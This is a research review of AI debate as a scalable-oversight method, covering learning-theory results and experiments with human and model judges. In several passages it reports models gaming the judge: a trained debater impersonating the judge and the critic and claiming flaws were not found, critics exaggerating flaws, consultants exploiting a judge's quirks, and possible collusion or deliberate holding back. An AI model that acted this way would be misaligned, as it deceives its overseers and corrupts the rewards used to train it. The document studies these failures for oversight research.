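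It is less clear that the standard matters for real training. Leaving out the unwinnable cases doesn't change which of Bob's replies earns the most reward in any particular round. If training rewards Bob for beating the Alice he actually meets, contradicting her earns reward whenever she uses the weaker argument, and agreeing never does. He should learn this as soon as he tries both. Google DeepMind's critic had the opposite problem early in training, when it won nearly every debate.

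But the failure becomes realistic if Bob never tries contradicting her, because of exploration hacking or collusion. The developer would see Alice winning every debate, just as they would if she were honest and right.

### Opponents or partners

Debate could also be cooperative, with Bob raising objections to help the pair find the truth. Lechner and colleagues give an example where this seems to help a lot. The example has one special question, whose answer is unknown, and an endless supply of ordinary questions, whose answer the debaters know is always no. The judge always gives the right verdict on the special question. On each ordinary question, Alice has to guess which of two arguments will work, and if Bob opposes her, he wins whenever she guesses wrong.

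If the ordinary questions keep coming, Alice loses half her rounds whatever she does, so her worst-case regret is at least T/2. Guessing yes or no at random on the special question and ignoring every verdict also loses half the rounds, so this strategy is also optimal in the worst case. But if the special question comes up every time, an Alice who plays this way keeps being wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters guess once, remember the verdict and make at most one mistake.

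The authors conclude that training cooperating debaters is a promising and neglected direction. The example supports this less than it seems to, because an opposed Alice could also remember the verdict. If she guesses at random the first time and then follows the judge, her worst-case regret is still T/2, but she makes at most one mistake. Bob's replies to the special question don't affect the verdict. The example shows that worst-case regret is too coarse a standard to rule out foolish strategies, not that having an opponent stops Alice from learning.

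Cooperation is also hard to reward in practice. The cooperating pair is supposed to minimise mistakes, but a developer can't base a reward on mistakes that nobody observes. Rewarding both debaters when Alice wins would encourage them to fool the judge together. The theorem covers a learning algorithm designed to cooperate, but it doesn't show how to train a model to behave like one.

For cooperating debaters who choose their moves without randomness, the paper describes the worst case exactly with a number d, the debate learning dimension. This is the most mistakes that any sequence of questions and verdicts can force on the best possible learner. If d is finite, the best learner makes at most d mistakes, however many questions it gets. For each question, it considers every judge that fits the verdicts so far and chooses the answer and arguments that minimize its total mistakes in the worst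 case. If d is infinite, no learner that plays without randomness can guarantee a limit on its mistakes.

### What wrong verdicts cost

The analysis so far assumes that the judge is never wrong. When Lechner and colleagues allow k wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to k times d.

The example has one question and 4d possible arguments. Either the answer is no, or it is yes and exactly one argument proves it. The judge says yes only after hearing that argument. Alice and Bob can each try one argument per round, so with d = 10 they can test all 40 in 20 rounds. If Alice alternates between yes and no during those rounds, she is wrong ten times and then knows the answer.

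Now suppose the judge fails to understand the decisive argument the first five times it comes up. The debaters have to try every argument six times before they can be confident that the answer is no. If yes and no are equally likely at the start, any strategy averages at least 30 mistakes over 120 rounds (25%). The judge is wrong in at most five of those rounds (about 4%).

(The proof as printed gives a higher figure, about 50 mistakes. That is too high, because always answering no while testing each pair of arguments six times averages about 31.5. The proof overlooks that yes becomes less likely with each failed test. The corrected total still grows with k times d.)

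In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the correct answer after each question, with a few errors, and its error rate approaches the rate of errors in that feedback. In debate, its error rate can stay many times higher. Lechner and colleagues also prove that one method makes at most 16kd mistakes on average. It runs 4k copies of the learner, answers by majority vote, and shows each verdict to only one randomly chosen copy, so k wrong verdicts can mislead at most k copies.

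These wrong verdicts are chosen to do as much damage as possible. Occasional random errors would usually do less damage, because the debaters could repeat an argument and see which verdict the judge gives most often. The lower bound is a better model of systematic error, such as a judge who repeatedly misunderstands one kind of argument. AISI's theorists worry most about systematic error, and the result suggests that it could harm training as well as the final verdicts.

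### Should learning come first?

Lechner and colleagues think most theorists have focused too much on how to check that a trained system gives correct answers, and have largely ignored how to train a system to give them. They also doubt that future AI systems will outdo people mainly through raw computing ability. Any physical computer can probably be simulated efficiently by a standard theoretical one, so even a superhuman system is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of problems in NP, let alone PSPACE. AlphaFold can predict the shapes of proteins because it has learned something about the proteins that occur in nature. They conclude that "learning should be at the centre of any investigation into scalable oversight."

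The criticism applies to the 2018 theorem, whose debaters can compute anything. It applies less to the later theorems, which limit the debaters' computing power and don't assume that the debaters' knowledge comes from computation. UK AISI also addressed training in its 2025 agenda, where it wrote that its guarantees are about equilibria and that it needed "some reason to believe that converged training implies game equilibria".

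The learning results also depend on the complexity theory they are used to criticise. Their definition of a judge requires that, for every question, some way of arguing for the right answer beats every reply and no way of arguing for the wrong answer does. Complexity theorists are trying to find debate rules that make this true. If the rules let obfuscated arguments win, better learning will make the debaters better at obfuscation.

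Each approach leaves out the other's main obstacle. Lechner and colleagues say the debaters can't know which judge they face, because then they would also know every answer. But knowing the judge gives a debater every answer only if the debater has unlimited computing power. For example, anyone can learn to check whether particular values for the variables make a formula true without being able to tell whether such values exist. Real debaters have to learn what persuades the judge and also find the arguments.

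The rules can also make learning easier. Under the sensitivity rules published in October 2026, a short program could play Bob, so only Alice would need training and her environment wouldn't change as she learned. This avoids having two players adapt to each other, which is much of what makes learning in games hard. It seems more sensible to design the rules with training in mind than to argue about which comes first.

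### Singular learning theory

Ordinary learning theory can guarantee that training gets close to the best solution only when the problem is convex, meaning roughly that the error forms a single bowl and every downhill path leads to the bottom. Training a neural network is not a convex problem. UK AISI hopes that singular learning theory, which deals with models where many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour, will do better. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* lists two open problems. One is whether singular learning theory or another theory could detect that a model is stuck at a local minimum. The other is to find a learning rate that would guarantee convergence to an equilibrium where honesty is the best strategy.

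The theory uses a number called the local learning coefficient, written λ, to measure how complex a solution is. A simple solution has a low λ, because a large region of nearby weights does almost as well. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, most of them at Timaeus, extended the theory to reinforcement learning. They proved that, after n episodes, an idealised learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of

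n × regret + λ × log n

Regret here is how far the strategy's average reward falls below the best possible. Early on, the complexity term matters more, so the learner can use a simple strategy that earns less. As n grows, the regret term comes to outweigh the complexity term, and the learner switches quite suddenly to a more complex strategy that earns more.

The formula shows roughly what this could mean for debate. Under the sensitivity rules with a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, a careful liar may lose only one run in 64. Suppose an honest strategy's λ is ten higher than the liar's, perhaps because honesty requires knowing the answers. The idealised learner would then favour lying until about 5,500 episodes. With six levels, the liar may lose only one run in 4,096, and the learner would favour lying until about 540,000 episodes. The difference of ten is invented, and nobody has measured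 λ for an honest debater.

Elliott and colleagues tested their prediction on a simulated mouse looking for cheese in a grid of 121 cells. The cheese was often in the top-left corner, and otherwise could be anywhere. In the run they illustrate, the mouse first moved up or left at random, then headed reliably for the top-left corner, and only later went to wherever the cheese was. With each change in behavior, its regret fell sharply and its estimated λ rose, as predicted. In the middle stage, the mouse did well whenever the cheese was in the corner, but its rule was wrong in general. If a debater stopped at a stage like that, its flat reward curve would be a misleading sign that it had finished learning.

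This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one small network with one player. The theorem describes an idealised statistical learner, and the paper calls its exact relationship to gradient descent an open challenge. In most debate training the opponent also changes, which neither the theorem nor the experiment covers. The safety case sketch mentions, as an early idea, a related tool that estimates how a network would respond to a change in its training data. If a small amount of new data would greatly increase the reward, the model may have been holding back.

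### The distance to real training

| Work | Who is learning | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Players who can look up good replies | Average play approaches an equilibrium | How to find good arguments |
| Buzaglo and colleagues | Similar players, with few good messages | Regret needn't depend on the number of possible messages | Whether the good messages are honest |
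| Lechner and colleagues | Debaters who consider every possible judge | Exact limits on mistakes when they cooperate | Limits on computing power |
| Elliott and colleagues | One idealised statistical learner | Training moves from simple strategies to better, more complex ones | A changing opponent, and a proven link to gradient descent |

None of these learners is a language model that updates its weights from sampled debates. The debaters in Lechner and colleagues' strongest results keep a list of every judge consistent with what they have seen so far, and no network could store that list for a realistic judge. Their worst-case results also allow strategies that gradient training would probably abandon. So we can't conclude from these results that debate training will fail or that it will work.

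A theorem that training always reaches the honest equilibrium is probably too much to hope for. *Exploiting hidden structures in non-convex games for convergence to Nash equilibrium* (2023) notes hardness and impossibility results even for finite games, which are much simpler. It proves convergence for networks when the game has a simple convex form hidden beneath the weights. To apply that result to debate, someone would have to show that debate has such a form.

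A guarantee about a test after training would be easier to get, and would be enough for the safety case. If neither debater can gain more than a small amount while the other is frozen, then by definition they are close to an equilibrium. Training Bob against a frozen Alice gives a lower limit on what he could gain. An upper limit would require the missing theorem, which would bound how much better the best possible Bob could be than the one training found. With Alice frozen, Bob is the only learner in an unchanging environment, which is the case Elliott and colleagues study. The theorem would also have to cover a Bob who holds back on purpose, which their theory doesn't.

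The test would have to be very precise. In the earlier example for prover-estimator debate, each player's reward had to be within 1/25,600 of the best possible. If each debate gave a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, it would take about 160 million debates just to reduce the standard error of the average reward to that size. Protocols that tolerate larger departures from equilibrium could be tested with far fewer debates, and complexity theorists are best placed to design them.

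## Do judges decide better after a debate? Tests without training

Training models to debate is expensive, so most experimenters have started with tests that don't require it. They have people or models argue, show the exchange to a judge, and count how often the judge picks the right answer.

### Debates about short stories

The earliest of these tests were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to read long texts, mostly science-fiction stories, and argue for one of two answers to a question, quoting up to three passages as evidence. The researchers gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with the story and asked which answer was right. On about half of the questions, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations added, and 71.7% with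 both the quotations and the arguments. The pattern was similar on the other questions, so the quotations helped but adding the arguments gave no further benefit. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the workers said they distrusted the arguments and ignored them.

The writers had worked separately, so their arguments did not respond to each other. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same team paid for counter-arguments and gave 16 carefully chosen judges up to five minutes per judgement. The judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with them, and 72.2% after also reading the counter-arguments. None of these differences was statistically significant.

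In both studies the judges could search the story themselves, and the comparison group already had the best quotations from each side, so the arguments had little to add.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested judges who could not read the story. The debaters were mostly members of New York University's debate team. They could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotations, so a round revealed at most 1.8% of an average story. The judge decided when to stop and lost a little of their score for each extra round. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a session with a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debates were also about a third shorter than consultant sessions.

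When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate was no better than consultancy. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at deceiving a judge as a consultant, or at arguing as a debater. Their analysis of the wrong verdicts in the human experiments supports this. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which a more skilled consultant would do more often. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debate, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation, which a more skilled debater would do less often.

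The two groups in the human comparison don't match perfectly, because the team started collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't design the consultancy test until June. All 19 participants worked for the university.

### Why hidden evidence makes debate look better

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues repeated the hidden-story test with language models as debaters, and again found that debate helped weaker judges. Google DeepMind's 2024 study with weak model judges added mathematics, coding and logic questions, where the judge could see everything the debaters could. Debate helped much less on these questions and was often no better than letting the judge answer alone. It made verdicts worse when the judge was the same model as the debaters or much weaker.

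The hidden story probably explains much of the difference. Suppose one sentence in the story settles the question. In a debate, the honest side can always quote it. A consultant will quote it only when arguing for the right answer; otherwise, the judge has to notice that something is missing. Debate therefore does better partly because it brings out more of the evidence, even if the judge is no better at telling a good argument from a bad one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* similarly notes that debate's advantage shrinks once the judge can read the passage.

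This matters because the theorems assume that the judge can't follow the whole argument, and that an opponent can lead the judge to the one step where it fails. A test with a hidden story mostly measures whether the debaters quote the right passage. Hidden evidence resembles some real cases, such as an AI agent that has read a million lines of code its supervisor will never open, but those supervisors also have to follow difficult reasoning.

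*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* tested the complexity argument more directly, using pictures, as the 2018 digit experiment did. With a fixed judge, consultancy led to worse choices as the AI agent became more capable, but debate did not. However, debate was barely better than averaging the judge's own opinions over many random partial views of the picture. The paper concludes that the opponent mostly made the judge harder to exploit, and did not let it settle harder questions. When the researchers also trained the judge, debate and consultancy did about equally well. The paper doesn't rule out that debate would do better in other settings.

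The judge in the 2018 digit experiment was also fixed, so this result is a reason to doubt that the honest player succeeded there because of the power the theorem describes.

### When a critic helps a weaker model

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal, is the most careful recent test in which nothing is hidden from the judge. A strong model, the proposer, solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle from ARC-AGI-2. A second copy, the critic, reads the solution and says whether it agrees. The two then argue for two rounds, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. This is a fairer baseline than the consultant that must argue for the wrong answer half the time, because the proposer never has to argue against its own judgment.

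The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles, all with known answers. They measured verdicts by macro-F1, the average of the judge's separate scores on correct and incorrect solutions. If three quarters of the solutions are correct, a judge who always says "correct" has an accuracy of 75% but a macro-F1 of about 43%.

The last two columns come from a review of transcripts and show how often the judge had worked through the problem itself when it reached a correct verdict.

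| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
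| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions that it rejected barely changed. Accepting fewer wrong solutions is the more useful improvement for training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

The researchers found two conditions that hold in the three successful pairings but not in the other two. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's objection. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge working alone, and the judge checked less once the critic had spoken.

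The evidence for these conditions is suggestive but thin, since there are only five pairings, and the researchers call the rule a hypothesis. Both conditions fail in the same two pairings, so the data can't show whether failing just one would be enough to spoil a debate. All the puzzle pairings succeeded, and the puzzles were much harder for the judges, so the type of task may also matter. The size of the gain also depends on the wording of the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the first Qwen pairing gained only 7.3 points, because the judge did better without a critic. The researchers didn't repeat the puzzle pairings with that prompt, so those gains may also be too high.

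They suggest that developers check both conditions before using debate to supply rewards. That seems sensible, but measuring whether a critic beats the judge requires an answer key. On questions nobody can check, a developer would have to assume that results from checkable questions still hold, an assumption that worries AISI's theorists.

In a post updated in June 2026, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the three researchers added a mathematics setting and described the requirement as a minimum level of judge capability. That capability can't simply be the ability to solve the task, because Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself and benefited from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and didn't.

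A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?* pointed out that the debaters and the judge always came from the same family of models. They might communicate unusually well with one another, or share the same blind spots. The researchers thought shared blind spots were more likely and planned to test debaters and judges from different families. A company that uses its previous model to judge its next one would have the same problem.

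### One critique does most of the work

In the three successful pairings, the judge did as well after reading only the solution and the critic's opening statement as after reading the full debate. The verdict was the same in 94% to 99% of cases. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a similar result for trained debaters arguing about stories, where judges were as accurate after one turn as after two.

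The successful judges were also about as accurate as the critic, within three points on macro-F1. In effect, the judge adopted the critic's opinion. This is useful if the critic is sincere, and here it probably was, because it could agree with the proposer and got no reward for winning. Debate training changes these incentives. Google DeepMind's critic was rewarded only when the judge rejected the solution, and it learned to insist that solutions had catastrophic flaws. A test with a sincere critic therefore shows that good advice helps a weak judge who can use it, but not that competition produces good advice.

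The result also fits poorly with the theorems, in which debate's power comes from many turns or from splitting a claim several times. If one critique captures all the benefit, the questions may be short enough for a judge to settle by checking one objection. For example, a judge can often confirm a counterexample to a program by tracing a few lines. Obfuscated arguments should matter only when no single objection is decisive, so these tasks are unlikely to reveal them.

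### Choosing the best of many arguments

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, has tried to get closer to training conditions without training a model. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, its team worked with two mentors from the theoretical side: Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the 2025 safety case sketch, and Simon Marshall, who co-wrote the paper on how many bits a judge has to read. Best-of-n means sampling n answers from a model and keeping the one that the judge scores highest. Like training, it favors answers that the judge scores highly, but it doesn't change the model.

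For each question, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took about 52,500 calls to the model and cost about $500 per question. A weaker model scored every exchange. The team could then calculate what would happen if each player chose its best move from any number of samples, with the proposer picking the solution that survives the strongest critiques. They did this for 28 questions on programming, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and formal proofs in Lean, chosen because Sonnet got them right at most 60% of the time.

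Without a critic, choosing the solution the judge scored highest out of several raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles. On programming, it raised the judge's score but lowered accuracy, so it was selecting solutions that fooled the judge. Adding a critic prevented this on programming and Lean. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming and the puzzles but lowered accuracy on Lean, where giving the proposer more time to think worked better than debate.

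Choosing the strongest critique instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference overall. A follow-up comment under the post suggests that extra critiques help mostly when the judge's scores are averaged over many critiques. Picking the most damaging critique mattered only on programming questions with a rebuttal. If this holds during training, developers could use a fixed critic and save the computing power needed to train Bob. The authors don't draw this conclusion. Their error bars are too wide to detect a small benefit, and a stronger critic might matter only once the proposer has learned to beat the ordinary one.

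One of the published transcripts shows why a more persuasive critique isn't always a better one. The problem asks how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point in a star-shaped network, and the proposer's formula is wrong. Both critiques tested the formula on a centre with two outer points, where it gives 6. The weaker critique concluded that 6 was correct, and the judge stayed 59% confident in the solution. The stronger one gave the answer as 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. The post presents this as a successful counterexample, but the true answer is 5. The first step reaches one outer point, the second returns to the centre, and reaching the other outer point then takes three more steps on average. The judge was right to reject the formula, but it was persuaded by a wrong calculation. A similarly confident mistake might have worked just as well against a correct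 formula.

The experiment also imitates training poorly in other ways. The judge answered with a single word, although the main programming results held when the team let it reason first. The critics couldn't reason privately, so they often listed several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. By then, the judge had reason to distrust them. Because the team optimised each question separately, it couldn't see whether a model would learn one trick that fools the judge across questions, which is what a developer should fear most.

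### People and models as judges

Most of these experiments used only people or only models as judges, which makes it hard to tell whether the two respond differently to debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both on the same debates in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic passenger aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in a pair, with three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general subject.

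The human part of the study had 507 participants in five conditions, and each person judged one exchange. After reading a debate, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The researchers conclude that debate improves human judgement but consultancy doesn't.

This is real evidence for debate, but weaker than it first appears. The percentages fit a group of 92 people in the debate condition, with 38 right beforehand and 53 afterwards. That improvement is statistically significant, but 53 out of 92 isn't reliably better than chance. The debate group also started with an unusually low score, so if many of its members were guessing, some of the rise towards 50% could have happened without any argument. After the exchange, people who had read a debate were about nine percentage points more accurate than people who had talked to a consultant,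 but groups of this size could easily differ that much by chance. The improvement from before to after is stronger evidence for debate than the final scores.

Another condition tested whether people had learned something general. They read a debate about one statement and then judged a different statement on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, close to the result for the original statement, but again not significantly better than chance.

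The results for model judges depended on the model:

| Judge, with no belief added | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| People, for comparison | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2, Gemma and the human judges were statistically significant. The model judges are "weaker" than the debater, but most of them were far more accurate than the human judges, both before and after the debate. The models had probably seen the facts in training, so they had little to learn from a debate, which could only make them less confident. The people mostly didn't know the facts and learned something new from the debate. As in the hidden-story tests, debate seems to help most when it provides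 missing information.

To make a fairer comparison, the researchers told models to hold a false general belief, so that they had something to correct. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told each model, unlike the people with false beliefs, to answer sincerely from the assigned viewpoint and also to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough. They acknowledge that the models may have been balancing conflicting instructions rather than revising a belief.

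The difference between human and model judges may also come from how developers train models. Carro and colleagues cite the 2024 Google DeepMind study's suggestion that models trained to answer questions directly have little practice at judging debates. In the gpt-oss pairing, the judge stopped checking once a critic spoke, which looks like an example of this. If so, training the judge might fix it. Practice may also help people. The judges in the New York University study judged many debates and learned the correct answer after each one, while Carro's participants each judged one.

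Using several judges helped people more than models. When the researchers combined people's verdicts by vote, giving confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Panels made up of copies of one model did no better with seven members than with three, and forcing three copies to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In those panels, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. Panels of different models improved after discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3% with seven members. This supports the theorists' concern about systematic error, because adding more copies of a judge doesn't cancel a mistake they all share.

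### What better verdicts say about training

These experiments can show whether a critic improves the reward a developer would use at the start of training, and in some settings it does. The Elasky results are particularly useful because they measure how often a judge would reward a wrong answer.

Tests without training give much less evidence about what happens once training starts. Suppose a judge accepts only 5% of a model's wrong solutions. This looks excellent in a test, but training will push the model towards whatever the accepted 5% have in common. The best-of-n tests reproduce a mild version of this, and in some cases the judge's score and the true accuracy moved in opposite directions with only ten solutions to choose from.

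A disappointing test isn't conclusive either. The best-of-n post points out that training can work even if judges don't become more accurate, as long as their verdicts are informative on average. Kenton and colleagues also argue that the main benefit of debate appears during training.

The liars in these tests are also probably too weak. Companies train their models to be truthful, so a model told to defend a false statement hasn't practised doing it. A model rewarded for winning would get better at deception, and its honest opponent would get better at exposing it. The New York University study suggests that the honest side gains more from skill, but its evidence comes from comparing student debaters with GPT-4.

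### What they say about the theorems

None of the language-model or human tests described here used the rules from the recent theorems, but some of the results are relevant to the theorems' assumptions.

One assumption is that the judge answers a small question correctly whoever raises it. The gpt-oss judge didn't behave this way, since it checked 82% of the time without a critic and only 31% with one. Showing the judge only the last sub-claim, without the surrounding argument, might avoid the problem. Another assumption is that the honest debater can find the evidence it needs, but human debaters failed to do so in 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict. The best-of-n experiments come closest to testing whether play near an equilibrium is honest, because they search for each side's best reply. But they search only the arguments the model wrote, so they can't rule out a better one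 that it never produces.

The trial with planted lies suggested earlier could also test the judge. One group of judges would see only the sub-claim where the debate ends, and another would read the whole exchange. The comparison would show whether narrowing the dispute helps a judge, not just whether having a critic does. A fair comparison of people and models would match them by how often they are right before the debate.

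The most important number would be the judge's error rate on the final sub-claim. In the earlier three-level example of the sensitivity rules, honest debaters have to lose well under 1.6% of the time to stand out from a careful liar. Measuring an error rate of about 1% with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points takes roughly 1,100 judgements. That is about twice the size of Carro's human study, but each judgement would be much shorter.

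The researchers should also repeat the test with the liar choosing the most persuasive of 1, 10 and 50 versions of each sub-claim. If the judge's error rate rises with the number of versions, real training would probably raise it further, and a theorem that treats the judge as a reliable oracle wouldn't apply.

Arcadia's team wants to study protocols that split a problem into simpler sub-claims, but its method becomes expensive in longer debates. Adding one more turn with 20 samples would raise the cost per question from about $500 to $10,000. The sensitivity rules would avoid part of that cost because they don't require a search for Bob's best move.

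## What happened when language models were trained to debate

Researchers have published only a few experiments that train models to debate. The early ones used stories that the judge couldn't read, and tested whether better debaters led to better verdicts. Most of those from 2026 use mathematics problems, and test whether the model's own answers improve.

### The first attempts

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) described training versions of Claude 2 to debate questions about stories from QuALITY. One model wrote an argument for each of two answers, without seeing the argument for the other side, and a second model judged. The judge couldn't read the story, but a program checked which quotations were genuine. The winning argument received a reward that grew with the judge's confidence, and the losing one received an equal penalty.

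Radhakrishnan trained the judge at the same time, on 1,586 questions with known answers. After 50 steps, its accuracy on 500 new questions had risen from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge with the same training but no arguments to read stayed at about 67%, so the improvement came from reading debates better. But for any one version of the judge, accuracy didn't clearly rise with the debaters' skill. That was disappointing because developers can train a judge this way only on questions whose answers they know.

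Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael found in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) that a judge became more accurate as debaters got better at winning. The debater was Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and the judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that stayed fixed throughout. At each turn the debater wrote two versions of a speech, the debate continued from each, and the debater was trained to prefer the version that left the judge more confident in its side. The trained debater beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Training consultants, which argue for an answer without an opponent, made them more persuasive but didn't improve the judge's accuracy.

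With training, the debaters nearly doubled the number of words they quoted from the story. The consultants quoted less and repeated themselves, and 98% of the material quoted in the last consultant's second speech had already appeared in its first. When a different judge, GPT-4o, evaluated the speeches, it ranked the debaters almost exactly as the training judge had (a correlation of 0.98). It agreed much less with the training judge about the consultants (0.51), apparently because they had learned that judge's quirks.

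Most of the benefit of debate came from showing judges the evidence for both answers, and the debaters' replies to each other added little. Across the whole of training, judges were right 77% of the time after a debate, 75% after reading two consultants who had not seen each other's cases, and 68% after reading a single consultant. The oversight was also unusual, because the judge was a far stronger model than the debaters and its only disadvantage was that it could not read the story. The four-point gain is evidence that training to win can help a judge, but it was measured on 433 test questions of a type that already favoured debate.

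### Google DeepMind's experiment

In the earlier experiments, a debater often had to defend a wrong answer, so training could improve its arguments but not its answers. Kenton and colleagues (2026) stopped assigning sides and let Alice choose her own answer. The problems in their study resemble those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students.

One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model plays both roles, and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, never changes. On its own the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. Each round of training works as follows:

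1. Alice reasons privately, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob reads the solution, reasons privately, and writes a critique within a word limit.
3. The judge reads both and decides eight times, independently, whether Alice's final answer is right.
4. Alice's reward is the share of the eight verdicts in her favour, and Bob gets the rest. If six verdicts favour Alice, she earns 0.75 and he earns 0.25.
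5. Bob loses reward for each word over the limit.

The researchers compared this with RLAIF, in which the judge sees only Alice's solution, and with training on the correct answers, which gives a rough upper limit. At their best, the models solved 72.6% of held-out problems with RLAIF, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the correct answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between RLAIF and training on the correct answers.

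Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate's peak is higher than RLAIF's at 99.87%, but they warn that this is overconfident because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent, and attempts at a hard problem tend to fail together. If the effective sample were a quarter of the nominal size, the same gap would give a probability of about 93%. They also chose each run's best stage using the same problems they then scored it on, which slightly inflates every method's score. The comparison pools four debate runs and three RLAIF runs, and there was only one run with the correct answers. The two-point gain is probably real, but the 45% figure is rough.

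The more important difference came after the peak, when accuracy held up only with debate. The researchers attribute this to how well the judge kept telling right solutions from wrong ones, which they measured with the Matthews correlation coefficient. The coefficient is 1 for a judge that is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

This measure is needed because Alice's reward can rise without her getting better at mathematics. Suppose she solves 70 problems out of 100 correctly, and the judge accepts 63 of the correct solutions and 9 of the wrong ones. Her reward is 0.72 and the coefficient is 0.61. Later in training, she still solves 70, but the judge accepts 68 of the correct solutions and 24 of the wrong ones. Her reward rises to 0.92 and the coefficient drops to 0.29. In the real runs, the coefficient fell steadily with RLAIF and held up for much longer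 with debate.

### How Alice fooled the judge

When Alice had no opponent, she learned to write comments as if they came from the judge or from Bob, who was absent. Such comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one published example, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. Alice assumed that letter 9 must come first after lunch, which gives 128. But the secretary could have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it could arrive at any point during the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters are left, there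 are k + 2 possible orders, and the correct total is 704. Alice also wrote that "Bob can't find flaws" and that the judge found the logic clean, then ended with several remarks about being rewarded, and the judge accepted the solution.

Tricks like this carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. When the researchers trained Alice on correct answers, Alice earned much more reward on the training problems than on new ones. The difference was small under both forms of training with a model as judge. The researchers suggest that a judge has the same blind spots on every question, while a mathematical skill may help with only a few. If so, a small number of questions on which the judge is easy to fool could make a model behave worse on many others.

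With Bob present, Alice stopped impersonating the judge, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally claimed that a problem was flawed. Bob's best critiques were useful. In one debate, Alice calculated the minimum of an expression as about 15.86, when it is about 15.97. Bob pointed out in fewer than 100 words that her answer relied on a case that can't occur, and the judge ruled against her. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate their findings, so the examples don't show how often Bob was this helpful.

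### Had the players stopped improving?

A flat reward curve could mean that the two players have stopped learning or that they are improving at the same speed. To find out which, the researchers had Alice play against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice improved against a fixed Bob until about 40% of the way through training, and Bob improved against a fixed Alice until about 25%. After that, neither made consistent progress, and there was no clear sign that they were cycling through the same strategies.

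This is a rough version of the frozen-Alice test in the safety case sketch, but playing against neighbouring versions of Bob can't show whether a very different Bob would do better.

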